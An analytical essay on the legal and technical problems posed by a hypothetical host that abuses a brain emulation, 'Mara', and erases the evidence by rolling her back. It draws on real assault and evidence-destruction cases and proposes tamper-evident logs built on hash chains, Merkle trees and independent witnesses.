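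Under that rule, Mara's time to sue would start running only when she learned what the host had done, probably from an investigator. She should therefore receive legal advice at the same time.

### Why careful offenders are missing

Both French cases came to light through complaints about something else, and the Manchester case because one man woke up. All three offenders had kept detailed records of what they did. But offenders who keep no records are much less likely to be caught, so the known cases are a biased sample. They don't show that such people usually keep records, or that police who search a guilty host's drives will probably find some.

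Suppose 100 people drug and assault others, 20 of them film it, and police search the homes of about ten of the 100 for unrelated reasons. The police would find films in about two homes. If the films are the only proof, everyone convicted will have filmed their crimes, although 80 of the 100 offenders never did.

The Sinaga investigation shows that a prosecution can depend on a recording even when police already know the offender. Police traced some men through still images from before 2015 that they found in Sinaga's flat. These men remember being there but not what happened, and no other evidence shows that he assaulted them. Without film, there was no case to prosecute, although the flat and the kind of memory gap were the same as in the filmed cases.

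A partial memory was not enough for police to find the attacker either. Two months before Sinaga's arrest, another man told police that he had woken in a strange room and later had flashbacks of an assault. He could not say which building he had been in. Officers checked two nearby hotels, found no guest who fitted his description, and got no further.

Even with Sinaga's records, not every victim's case reached court. The Manc's *Viewers react to BBC's harrowing Reynhard Sinaga documentary* gives the eventual estimate as 206 victims, of whom about 60 remained unidentified. The four trials covered 48 men, less than a quarter of that total. In the Pelicot case, about 20 of the 72 men police counted in the videos were not among the defendants.

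Whether a host keeps records will depend on why it hurts people. Pelicot and Sinaga treated their recordings as collections. Cameron kept records because he regarded his work as science, and *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*, a history of his research, notes that his publications clearly set out his methods and results. A host that torments emulations for pleasure, or calls it a test of their resilience, may leave plenty of evidence. Mara's host only wanted her to obey, so it had no reason to keep anything else once it had the password or the finished work.

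### How far the comparison goes

The trials show that a court can convict when the victim remembers nothing, provided that other evidence shows what happened and who did it. That answers one of the questions facing Mara's prosecutor. The human cases also suggest that if such evidence prevents the host from denying the act, the host will say that Mara agreed, and its employees will say that they believed she had.

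A recording would be better evidence against that defence in Mara's case than it was in the human cases. Pelicot's and Sinaga's victims were mostly silent, so defendants could claim the victims were pretending to be asleep. Mara was awake for 40 hours, and a full recording would show her asking the host to stop.

A recording of Mara's abuse would be weaker evidence that there was a victim than the films shown at Gisèle Pelicot's trial. Nobody at that trial had to prove that the woman in the films was a human being who could be wronged, but Mara's host could still dismiss the figure in the recording as a crude simulation.

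Drugs also erase memory less reliably than a rollback does. One of Sinaga's victims woke in time to fight, another recalled being unable to move his arms, and Gisèle Pelicot noticed her blackouts for years. After an exact rollback, Mara would notice at most a jump in her clock.

Human offenders also have to act in places where other people may see them. Men had to travel to Pelicot's house, and cameras outside Sinaga's building once filmed him leaving, then returning 60 seconds later with a man. A host, however, can start and end a branch without anyone entering or leaving the room.

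Le Scouarnec and Cameron were more like Mara's host, because they worked in institutions where having complete control over an unconscious person was normal. But the hospitals kept their own records of who was a patient and when. If the host is the only institution involved, it may hold both sets of records.

None of these cases resembles the variant. A man who remembers nothing that happened in Sinaga's flat may still know that he went out that evening and woke somewhere strange, but the surviving Mara has no such clue. A prosecutor would have to prove a crime against a victim whom nobody had reported missing, so the case would be more like the murder of an undocumented prisoner than any of these assaults.

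### Telling someone who remembers nothing

Once investigators have the evidence, they have to decide whether to tell the victim. Many of Sinaga's victims first learned for certain what he had done when the police visited them, as Greater Manchester Police acknowledged. In statements read to the court, one man said he had felt numb, shocked, embarrassed, betrayed and angry, and another called it "a day I will never forget".

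Sam Warner, who wrote a report on the psychological effects of Sinaga's crimes, told the BBC that people who were drugged may have flashbacks to being told about the assault instead of to the assault itself, because they become rape victims in their own eyes when they are told. Some of the men became suicidal or could not go to work or finish their degrees. Many told nobody else, and dozens did not want to go through the court process.

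Gisèle Pelicot learned of the crimes when police called her in for questioning and showed her some of her husband's photographs. She left him, taking two suitcases that she described as all that remained of 50 years together. One of Le Scouarnec's victims learned in a 2019 interview with investigators that he had raped her when she was 11 and in hospital with appendicitis. Her lawyer said the interview changed her life.

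These accounts show that learning of the crime can seriously harm victims, but they cannot show that victims would have been better off not knowing. Everyone who gave an account already knew, and nobody can interview a matched group of victims who were never told. The men whose statements reached the court may also differ from those who stayed away.

One reason to tell victims is that the truth may explain something they already suffer from. Ponting spent decades wondering why she thought as she did and what had happened to her. Gisèle Pelicot had years of blackouts without knowing that her husband was causing them. A victim who knows can also get treatment, claim compensation and answer a defendant who says she consented. An official quoted by Asian Express said that without the Manchester investigation, more victims would have remained unaware of what had happened to them and gone without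 specialist support.

Only part of this applies to Mara. After an exact rollback she has no nightmares to explain or injury to treat, so telling her might cause her first distress about that morning. But the safety argument for telling her is much stronger in her case. If she still runs on the host's machines, she can't properly decide whether to leave without knowing what the host did. If no one told her, she would stay calm but could be rolled back again the next day.

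The case for not telling a victim is stronger if police have already moved her somewhere safe, since she might live contentedly for years without knowing. But officials would be making that choice for her, and they might find silence convenient if they had ignored earlier warnings. The secret would also be hard to keep through a public trial, and hearing it from a journalist or a colleague would probably be worse than hearing it from someone trained to help. In Manchester, crisis workers accompanied the detectives on their visits, and a support programme continued afterwards.

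If a detective asks Mara whether she would like to know about something terrible that happened to her, she learns from the question that something did. It would be better to let every emulation record her wishes with an independent body before anything happens, much as patients can say before a genetic test which results they want to hear. An emulation could ask to know everything, only the bare facts, or nothing unless she is in danger. The host should not hold this record, since it could alter the record or choose victims who had asked not to know.

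If investigators told Mara about the abuse and rolled her back without her consent when the news devastated her, that would be another unwanted erasure. Testing the news on a copy first would only pass the distress to someone else. If Mara hears the truth and then freely asks to forget it, somebody she trusts should keep the information in case she later wants it back.

In the variant, telling the surviving Mara is more like informing a relative of a death. She had an ordinary morning herself, so her claim to hear about the copy is weaker than a victim's claim to hear about her own ordeal. But she may want to mourn, speak for the copy at the trial, or make sure the host never has a snapshot of her again. If she has recorded no wishes, investigators should at least tell her that the host copied her without permission, so that she can guard against it happening again.

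## Punishing the destruction of evidence

Pelicot and Sinaga kept films of their crimes, but Mara's host kept no record, and by restoring the 09:00 snapshot it destroyed the memory that would have been the main evidence against it. If too little evidence is left to convict the host of torture, the prosecutor can charge it with destroying evidence. The prosecutor can also ask the court to treat the loss as evidence against the host, or to admit anything Mara said before the erasure left her unable to testify about the abuse.

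Lawyers have already considered a milder version of the problem. In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, Kolber (2006) discussed drugs such as propranolol, a blood-pressure medicine that may weaken a traumatic memory if taken within about six hours of the event. He pointed out that an assault victim's memory is also evidence, which can help convict the attacker and protect other people. But only the victim has the nightmares, so victims who are free to forget may do so more often than is good for everyone else. American law already compromises between the victim's interests and the public's. For example, a court can order a witness to testify about what she remembers, but she generally has no duty to report a crime unprompted.

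Most of Kolber's examples involve people who want to forget, but he also foresaw an abuser who dampens a victim's memory so that she cannot help the police. Mara's host did this more thoroughly by rolling her back. The public has its own interest in the evidence, so a charge of destroying it does not depend on whether the rollback was amnesia or death, or on which Mara was the victim.

### Obstruction of justice

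In *State v. Holt* (1892), Maine's highest court held that getting a witness drunk to keep him from testifying was obstruction of justice. Kolber argues that tampering with a witness's memory could be obstruction too, under section 1503 of the federal criminal code, which punishes corrupt attempts to impede "the due administration of justice". But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Aguilar* (1995) that a defendant lacks the necessary intent if he does not know his actions are likely to affect a judicial proceeding. At 13:00 no court proceeding involved Mara, so this charge would probably fail.

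Section 1519 suits her case better. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Obstruction of Justice*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or tangible object, intending to impede an actual or contemplated federal investigation. The police need not have started investigating. The maximum sentence is 20 years, under the U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*.

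Mara's state at 12:59 should count as a record. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the section 1519 conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard. Four of the justices read "tangible object" to mean something used to record or preserve information, which excludes fish. A drive that holds a saved mind easily fits that definition.

The investigation must also concern a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. If no federal law protects emulations, the host can argue that there was nothing for an agency to investigate. A state could avoid this problem by enacting its own version of the offence, but it would still have to make the abuse itself unlawful. Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove why the host destroyed the record, and a case can fail on that point even when no one disputes who destroyed it.

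### The CIA's tapes and files

In 2002, CIA officers began filming the interrogation of a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. They wanted to show that he was already wounded when he reached a secret prison in Thailand, according to the Associated Press (2010). In November 2005, the agency destroyed 92 tapes, some of which showed waterboarding. Jose Rodriguez, the former head of the CIA's secret operations branch, ordered the destruction, according to the Press Herald.

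The CIA's director disclosed the destruction in December 2007, and the government opened a preliminary inquiry within days, according to Amnesty International's *USA* (2010). In January 2008 the attorney general appointed a prosecutor, John Durham, to lead a full investigation. On 9 November 2010, the week the limitation period expired, the Department of Justice announced that Durham would not pursue charges for destroying the tapes. Its statement gave no reasons, but Michigan Public's *No Charges In Destruction Of CIA Interrogation Tapes* (2010) cites two sources who said there was not enough evidence for an indictment.

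Investigators in the CIA tapes case knew what the tapes showed, when the agency destroyed them and who gave the order. They therefore probably lacked proof of intent, though the Justice Department never confirmed this. Jose Rodriguez, who ordered the destruction, wrote in his memoir that he had wanted to protect the officers who appeared on the tapes. When an offence depends on motive, it is hard to convict a defendant who has another believable motive, and a host can easily find one for erasing an emulation's memories.

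The CIA had earlier destroyed evidence about MKUltra, the programme through which it secretly funded Cameron's research in Montreal. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the agency's director Richard Helms and the programme's chief Sidney Gottlieb destroyed most of the original project records in 1973. An internal CIA inquiry two years later found that Gottlieb appeared to have authorised the destruction of the drug files, perhaps on Helms's instructions. According to another CIA document, the inquiry could not explain why some other MKUltra material was missing, since there was no record of its destruction. Gottlieb also had his secretary destroy a safe drawer full of his papers in June 1973, shortly before he retired. The National Security Archive describes the result as near-total impunity for the people and institutions involved.

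Some of the MKUltra accounts survived the 1973 destruction by accident. The MKUltra branch normally kept the financial papers for sensitive projects in its own files, but in 1970 the budget section sent some to a records centre as part of its own holdings. The CIA could not explain why. About 20,000 pages came to light in 1977 after a freedom of information request and led to Senate hearings, according to IBTimes UK's *What Was MK-Ultra?*. The article also reports a 2026 challenge to the agency's claim that the other files are gone, but the challenge is unverified.

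Both episodes left investigators more evidence than Mara's host would. After the CIA destroyed its records, some of its prisoners and patients could still describe what had happened to them. A rollback destroys the record and the victim's memory in one operation.

### Assuming the worst about what is missing

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against someone for losing or withholding evidence. The classic case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a piece of jewellery and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Since nobody could value the missing stones, the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them.

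Modern American courts are more cautious about lost computer data. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when someone loses data they should have kept for a lawsuit because they didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. The court may then take measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But it must find that the person meant to deprive the other side of the data before it may presume that the data was unfavourable or tell jurors that they may. Mara could use the rule if she sued her host and the law let her sue in her own name. She would have to show that, at 13:00, the host should have foreseen a lawsuit, which is difficult without first showing what it had done to her.

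The jury in *Armory* also had an advantage over Mara's, because the empty setting showed that there had been stones and it only had to presume their quality. If Mara can prove from the electricity meter that the host was running her during the missing four hours, an adverse inference can help establish what the host did to her. In the variant, she would have to prove that a second copy existed before a court could presume anything about how the host treated it.

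In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence limits the inference much more. The prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge cannot order jurors to presume one of them. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have understood an instruction to require such a presumption. Jurors can still treat the destruction of evidence as a sign of guilt, as they might treat running away from the police, and weigh it with the other evidence.

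A rollback by itself may be weak evidence of guilt. Suppose, with invented figures, that one host in 10,000 torments an emulation on a given morning and then rolls her back, while one innocent host in 100 performs a rollback for ordinary reasons. Of 10,000 hosts, about 101 will have performed a rollback that morning, and only one of them is guilty. The rollback raises the probability of guilt from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent, which might justify an investigation but is far too low to convict anyone.

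### Statements made before the silence

A defendant in an American criminal trial has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, but he can lose it by keeping a witness away, under a rule called forfeiture by wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), the appeal of a Utah man convicted of bigamy. His alleged second wife had testified at an earlier trial, but when an officer came to summon her again, Reynolds refused to say where she was and said she would not appear. The court allowed the prosecution to use her earlier testimony, on the principle that nobody may take advantage of his own wrong. It noted that Reynolds was in court and could have explained her absence, but chose not to.

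The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Giles v. California* (2008). Dwayne Giles shot his former girlfriend Brenda Avie six times and said it was self-defence. Three weeks before her death, Avie had told a police officer that he had choked her and threatened her with a knife. California's courts admitted her statement because Giles had made her unavailable by killing her. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the killing alone was not enough. A defendant forfeits the right to confront a witness only if he meant to stop the witness from testifying, and most murderers have other motives. Otherwise, a judge would take away a defendant's right by assuming that he had committed the murder he was on trial for. The court added that earlier abuse intended to stop a victim from seeking help could be evidence of this intent.

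Mara's host fits this test better than Giles did. Giles might have killed Avie out of anger, but erasing a victim's memory is an obvious way to stop her from reporting what happened. Under *Rule 804. Exceptions*, part of the federal rules of evidence, a witness who testifies that she does not remember the subject counts as unavailable, so the rule could apply even with Mara in the witness box. It also covers someone who merely acquiesced in silencing the witness. The legal commentary *Forfeiture by Wrongdoing* says tacit assent is enough, which could include a manager who let an engineer restore the snapshot without asking questions. The host would reply that it wanted a calm and productive worker back, and that her silence was a side effect.

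But the rule is useless if the victim said nothing that anyone else recorded. The absent wife in *Reynolds* had testified at a full trial, and Avie had spoken to the police. During her 40 hours, Mara could probably speak only to the host. If she managed to message a friend at 09:30 that the host was hurting her, the message could be very powerful evidence. The *Giles* opinion says that remarks to friends are not the kind of formal testimony the confrontation right covers, so the message would only have to satisfy the ordinary hearsay rules. In the variant, a message from the deleted copy would be just as useful, but the jury would have to be satisfied that the copy sent it, not the Mara who was working that morning.

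### "It was routine maintenance"

The host's best defence to an obstruction charge is that it was only doing maintenance, since restoring a recent snapshot is a normal way to clear software faults. A careful host could prepare this defence in advance by restoring every worker to her morning snapshot at 13:00 each day and describing the practice in its manual as a way of preventing fatigue. A rollback that erased a worker's memory of torture would then look exactly like any other day's rollback.

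Arthur Andersen used a similar defence. Its staff had shredded Enron documents under the firm's document retention policy, and the firm was convicted under a statute older than section 1519. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not properly told the jury that it must find the firm knew it was doing wrong. The court observed that companies commonly have such policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers do not ordinarily commit a crime by telling staff to follow a valid one.

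Prosecutors would find the maintenance defence easier to defeat if they had to prove only that the host knew it was destroying evidence, not that this was its purpose. Kolber describes *United States v. Neiswender*, a case under section 1503 that took this approach. Neiswender offered to guarantee an acquittal for $20,000 through a juror he falsely claimed to control. He only wanted the money, and a guilty verdict would have exposed his fraud. An appeal court still upheld his conviction for obstruction because he had at least been on notice that his scheme, if it worked, was likely to obstruct justice by making the defence lawyer less diligent.

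The same standard could also convict victims if courts applied it strictly. Kolber imagines a robbery victim who takes a memory-dampening drug to ease his distress, knowing it will spoil his testimony. Kolber thinks a prosecutor would be unlikely to charge the victim, and that medical necessity might be a defence. An emulation who asks her rescuers to erase her memory of being tortured would be in the same position, so any new law should expressly exempt her. Her rescuers could first help her record her testimony, which would preserve at least some of the evidence without making her live with the memory.

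A legislature could make it an offence for a host to roll back an emulation without recording it, whatever the host's purpose. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the host restored an earlier snapshot and made no record of doing so. A host could still roll an emulation back to clear a fault, provided it entered the time and reason in a log that it could not secretly change later. Pharmacists have a similar duty to keep registers of controlled drugs. The offence would also have to cover starting or deleting a copy without a record, because in the variant nobody rolled the surviving Mara back.

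A duty to keep records would also make a missing record much stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose that innocent hosts in the earlier example fail to record only one rollback in 10,000, while the guilty host never records its own. Over 100 mornings, the guilty host would leave about 100 rollbacks unrecorded and the innocent hosts about one. The probability of guilt given an unrecorded rollback would then be 99 per cent instead of 1 per cent, although this depends heavily on the failure rate, which is invented for the example.

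### What a host gains by erasing

A new offence of destroying evidence deters a host only if the penalty outweighs what the host gains by erasing the victim's memory. In an invented example, abuse carries a sentence of 15 years, and a host that leaves the memory intact has a 40 per cent chance of conviction. Its expected sentence is 0.40 × 15, or 6 years. If erasure cuts the chance of conviction to 2 per cent, the expected sentence falls to 0.3 years, a reduction of 5.7 years.

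Legislators often respond to a shocking crime by raising its sentence. Doubling the sentence for abuse to 30 years would make the expected sentence 12 years for a host that kept the memories and 0.6 years for one that erased them. Erasing would then spare the host 11.4 expected years, which doubles its incentive to erase. A host that was certain to erase would face only 0.3 more expected years than before.

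Suppose the sentence for abuse stays at 15 years, and courts convict hosts for half of all unrecorded rollbacks. To cancel the 5.7 expected years that a host saves by erasing, the sentence for the rollback must be 5.7 ÷ 0.5, or 11.4 years. (The match with the saving in the previous example is a coincidence.) A host that erases would then face 6 expected years, the same as one that does not.

| Law | Expected years without erasure | Expected years with erasure | Saved by erasing |
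|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years for abuse | 6 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 30 years for abuse | 12 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| 15 years for abuse, plus 11.4 for an unrecorded rollback | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Let *S* be the sentence for abuse, *p* the chance of conviction without erasure, *q* the chance with it, and *r* the chance of conviction for an unrecorded rollback. The rollback sentence that removes the advantage of erasing is *T* = *S*(*p* − *q*)/*r*. If legislators double *S*, they also have to double *T*, or erasing will again lower an abuser's expected sentence.

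The formula also shows that better detection would allow shorter sentences. A little over six years would be enough if courts punished 90 per cent of unrecorded rollbacks, but the sentence would have to be 57 years if they punished only 10 per cent. Offenders probably respond to the chance of being caught even more than the formula implies. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do.

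Expected years in prison are a crude measure when the host is a company, because a company cannot serve them. Its managers might let a junior engineer take the risk while the shareholders kept the profit. A law based on this calculation would therefore need both fines large enough to deter the company and prison sentences for the managers who gave the orders.

### Guilt without proof of purpose

Criminal lawyers would object that the new offence punishes people who meant no harm. An engineer might clear a fault without noticing that the connection to the log had failed, and 11.4 years in prison would be far too harsh for that. The opinion in *Reynolds* itself describes criminal intent as "generally an element of crime". In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court accepted that legislatures sometimes create offences that require no intent, such as selling impure food, but noted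 that the penalties are usually small and conviction does little damage to a person's reputation. The proposed offence would carry a long sentence, and a conviction would lead people to suspect the host of torture.

The objection is stronger if the records are unreliable. If innocent hosts in the example failed to record one rollback in 100, instead of one in 10,000, there would be as many innocent unrecorded rollbacks as guilty ones, and half of those liable to an 11.4-year sentence would have done only maintenance.

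Canadian law offers a partial answer. In *R v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised offences that require no proof of intent but allow defendants to avoid conviction by showing they took reasonable care. Under that rule, an engineer who had tested the log that evening would be acquitted, but a host that never checked its equipment would not.

A legislature could protect honest hosts further by dividing the offence according to what the host knew. A host that carelessly failed to record a rollback would be fined. Prison would be possible only if the prosecutor proved that the host knew it was leaving no record, but the prosecutor would not have to prove why. This would protect the engineer whose connection failed and still defeat the maintenance defence, because maintenance gives a host no reason to knowingly skip the log. Having to prove knowledge would make convictions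 rarer. If the chance of conviction fell from 50 to 40 per cent, the sentence needed to cancel the saving would rise from 11.4 years to about 14.

Some innocent people would still be at risk, such as a manager who knowingly skipped the log to save time during an emergency. A judge could reduce the sentence if the manager proved that reason. This would put part of the burden of proof on the defendant. *Reynolds* is only a limited precedent for that, because the burden there concerned the use of a witness's testimony, not guilt or punishment. But the manager knows why there is no entry and could have made one in a few seconds, whereas the prosecutor may have no other way to find out what happened.

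## Logs that show when they have been altered

Making it an offence not to record a rollback works only if the host cannot secretly rewrite its records afterwards. The host owns the computers that hold these records, so nobody can physically stop it from changing or deleting them. But computer scientists have found ways to make such changes detectable if somebody outside the host keeps a small piece of information.

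### Hashes and chains

Investigators check copied files using hashes, which are short codes of fixed length, often 32 bytes. With a good cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. A snapshot of Mara might fill 1.3 petabytes, but a 32-byte hash can identify it without revealing anything about her mind.

To build a hash chain, the host calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it. If *E*(*j*) is the *j*th entry, its hash is *Y*(*j*) = *H*(*Y*(*j* − 1), *E*(*j*)). Suppose the fifth entry records that the host restored Mara, and the host later changes "restored" to "paused". The fifth hash and every hash after it change. Anyone who noted the latest hash before the change can recalculate the chain and see that the hash they noted no longer matches.

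But if no outsider has kept an old hash, the host can recalculate the rest of the chain, and the new version will look as good as the original. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed sealing each entry with a new secret key. After writing an entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. A trusted outside machine knows the first key, so it can calculate all the others. An intruder who takes over at 13:00 finds only the current key and cannot work back to the keys used that morning.

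This design relies on the machine being trustworthy until an intruder takes control. It would protect an honest host's log from a corrupt engineer, but Mara's host controlled the machine from the start and could have kept the first key. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an attacker who controls a machine can make it write anything, and that cryptography can only reveal deletions, not prevent them.

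### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log for an operator that nobody trusts at any stage. Outside auditors regularly ask the operator to prove that it has not changed anything. This is slow with a hash chain, because the auditor needs every hash between the entry being checked and the latest one. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, that is 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach reduced the proof to about 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

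In a log of eight entries, the host hashes each entry, then combines the results in pairs to make four hashes, then two, then one. This last one, the top hash, depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the host supplies three hashes:

- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these hashes in turn. If the final result equals the top hash, the log contains entry 3.

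Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes, so 30 are enough for 2³⁰ entries, or roughly a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 960 bytes.

The auditor also needs to know that the host has not altered older entries since the last check. A consistency proof shows that the current log is the earlier log with new entries added at the end. Suppose the auditor kept the top hash from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The host supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If hashing the old top hash together with this one produces the new top hash, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but never more than log₂(*n*), rounded up, plus one, where *n* is the current number of entries (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version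 2.0*).

Mara's host might try to roll back the log along with Mara. Crosby and Wallach describe this attack, in which a dishonest operator returns its log to an earlier state and replaces the entries that followed. At 13:00 the host could restore the log from 09:00 and record that it had paused Mara for maintenance. The new log would contain no internal errors. But if an auditor had received a top hash at 11:00, the host could not produce a consistency proof connecting that hash to the new log.

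The host can still rewrite anything it has added since it last sent out a top hash. If the law required a new top hash every hour, a host that ran Mara at a thousand times human speed could torment her for 40 subjective hours 25 times before sending the next one. If the law required one every second, the host would have only about 17 subjective minutes. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda builds a small log that can publish a new top hash every second, which shows that this rate is practical at least for a small log.

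Mara would be a poor auditor of her own host, because an auditor needs a memory that the host cannot roll back. She could note the top hash at 11:00, but the rollback would erase her memory of it. At 13:00 she would remember only the hash from 09:00, and the rewritten log would be consistent with that one.

### Witnesses outside the host's control

A dishonest host could also keep two logs, showing the regulator one that properly records the rollback and Mara's representative another that records a pause. Each log would pass every test described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could get around their auditing system this way.

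Newer logs prevent this with witnesses, which are independent computers that sign top hashes. A witness signs only after checking a consistency proof against the last top hash it signed for the same log. It stores only that one hash per log, so it takes few resources to run. The regulator and Mara's representative would reject any top hash without enough signatures.

The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses the host has to corrupt. Valsorda requires two signatures from three witnesses. Any two pairs of those witnesses share at least one member, so the host would need at least one witness willing to sign both histories. In general, two groups of *q* witnesses chosen from *n* share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If the law required four signatures from five witnesses, the host would have to corrupt three.

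If Mara's representative accepted any three signatures out of ten, the host could show one history to three witnesses and another to the other seven. Valsorda points out that whoever checks the log would then need signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any eight must include one of the three. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, another logging project, describes the worst case, in which the two sides trust entirely different witnesses and the operator can show each group a different history.

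Witnesses should not run on the host's machines. A host that controlled a witness could roll it back too, and the witness would then sign the second history with no record of the first. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that custodians run as witnesses. A single team at Google is behind the network, and Transparency.dev says more independent operators would strengthen it.

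### Where such logs already exist

The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which let a browser confirm it has reached, say, a bank's real site. The bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) reports that a newer design lets Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, run huge logs with fairly modest resources. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the date for shutting down the organisation's older logs.

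Similar logs protect software and private messages. Google's Go Checksum Database records a hash for each version of shared programs, so nobody can secretly give one user a doctored copy. Apple, WhatsApp and Signal use related systems for the keys that encrypt messages. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, notes that an operator who hides entries from some users creates a permanent and easily detectable fork in the log.

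The most useful model for emulations is a new kind of web certificate that is still being tested. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced it for the Chrome browser, and *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) set out a draft standard. According to Google, an authority cannot issue one of these certificates without including it in a public tree. Emulation software could refuse to load a snapshot without proof that the log had already recorded the start of that run. A host could still replace the software or use an unregistered machine that never reports to the log.

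The comparison with certificates is imperfect because a bank knows which certificates it asked for and can recognise a false one, while Mara cannot recognise a false account of hours she doesn't remember. Someone else must therefore be able to find a rollback from the entries without her help.

### What a host would have to record

The table lists the events that a host should have to log. Every entry should also record the clock time and who authorised the event.

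| Event | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Start | A number for the branch, the hash of the snapshot it starts from, and the machine |
| Stop or pause | The hash of the state at that moment, and the reason |
| Copy | The numbers of the new branch and the branch it came from |
| Snapshot | The hash of the saved state |
| Restore | The hashes of the discarded and restored states, and the reason |
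| Deletion | The hash of the deleted state, and whether another copy exists |
| Change of speed | The old and new speeds |
| Regular reading | The total subjective time this branch can remember |

Each branch needs its own number because two runs from one snapshot would otherwise look like duplicate entries for one person. The hashes also help reveal editing. If the host stops Mara, changes a memory and restarts her, the hash at the restart will differ from the hash at the stop.

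Such a log would be small. With one reading per subjective minute, Mara would generate 14,400 entries a day. At 500 bytes each, these would take up 7.2 megabytes a day, or about 2.6 gigabytes a year. In Crosby and Wallach's test, their log handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core of an ordinary computer of the time, which is enough for about 10,500 emulations at Mara's speed.

### Mara's counter

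Suppose Mara's counter reads 1,000 subjective hours when the host takes the 09:00 snapshot. The log then records 10 more hours every hour, reaching 1,040 at 13:00. Immediately after the restore, it records 1,000 again. Subjective time cannot run backwards, so the drop proves that the host discarded 40 hours of her life. An auditor's computer could detect the drop automatically, without any other information about Mara.

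The readings between 09:00 and 13:00 are essential because without them the log would show 1,000 hours at both the snapshot and the restart, as it would after an innocent pause. The law should therefore require the host to log every pause when it begins, so that a gap in the readings with no logged pause would itself be suspicious.

In the variant, no counter falls. Mara's rises from 1,000 to 1,040 hours while she works, and the copy's does the same before the host deletes the copy. To cover both cases, the log could also record the total subjective time the host has run from Mara's snapshots. Subtracting the hours that at least one surviving branch remembers gives the hours erased. After the rollback, that is 1,040 − 1,000 = 40. In the variant, Mara and the copy each add 40 hours to the first 1,000, so the total is 1,080 and the hours erased are 1,080 − 1,040 = 40.

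This figure would be the same if the host had spent the time testing software, or had given Mara a 40-hour holiday and then removed the memory. The log proves that an emulation lived through those hours, but contains no evidence of what they were like. It also contains the hash of her state just before the restore, but nobody can reconstruct a mind from a 32-byte hash. The hash would be useful only if a copy of that state turned up, because the hash would prove that the copy was genuine.

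### Evidence of the missing hours

A legislature could require the host to give an independent depositary an encrypted copy of each discarded state. This would preserve the best evidence of what happened to Mara, but it would be expensive. At the low estimate of 1.3 petabytes per state, sending one over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 29 hours. If a host with 1,000 emulations rolled each one back once every 100 days, the depositary would accumulate 900 states, or about 1,170 petabytes, in 90 days.

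Random sampling would reduce the cost. The host would ask permission to delete each state, and the depositary would keep one in 20, chosen by a draw that the host could not predict. If a host tormented Mara on 100 mornings, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that the depositary kept at least one of those states, but if it did so only once, the chance would be 5 per cent. It would be better to keep every state that had lived more than, say, one subjective hour since the restored snapshot, and to sample the shorter ones, because long rollbacks erase the most and should be rare in ordinary maintenance.

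The danger of this remedy is that someone could steal a state and its key, run the woman in it and do whatever they liked to her. Splitting the key among three holders, so that any two can rebuild it, would make this less likely. If each holder independently had a 1 per cent chance of losing its part to a thief in a given year, the chance of a thief getting two parts would be about 0.03 per cent. The key could also still be rebuilt if one holder went out of business.

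Alternatively, the host's machines could record markers of distress, such as activity in the parts of Mara's emulated brain that process pain. One 8-byte reading for every subjective second of her 40 hours would fill about 1.2 megabytes, roughly a billionth of the size of a snapshot. But a sad film or a hard workout might look much like abuse. The record would also reveal very private information. An employer could use it to see which tasks Mara disliked, or how she felt about her manager.

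Crosby and Wallach's design can limit what inspectors see. Each branching point in its Merkle tree can store a summary value, such as the highest value below it, as well as a hash. They suggest that a bank's auditor could use these summaries to find every payment above a certain amount, with proof that the list is complete. An inspector could similarly ask for every minute when Mara's distress passed a set level. The host could not leave out a matching entry undetected, and Mara's ordinary moods would stay private.

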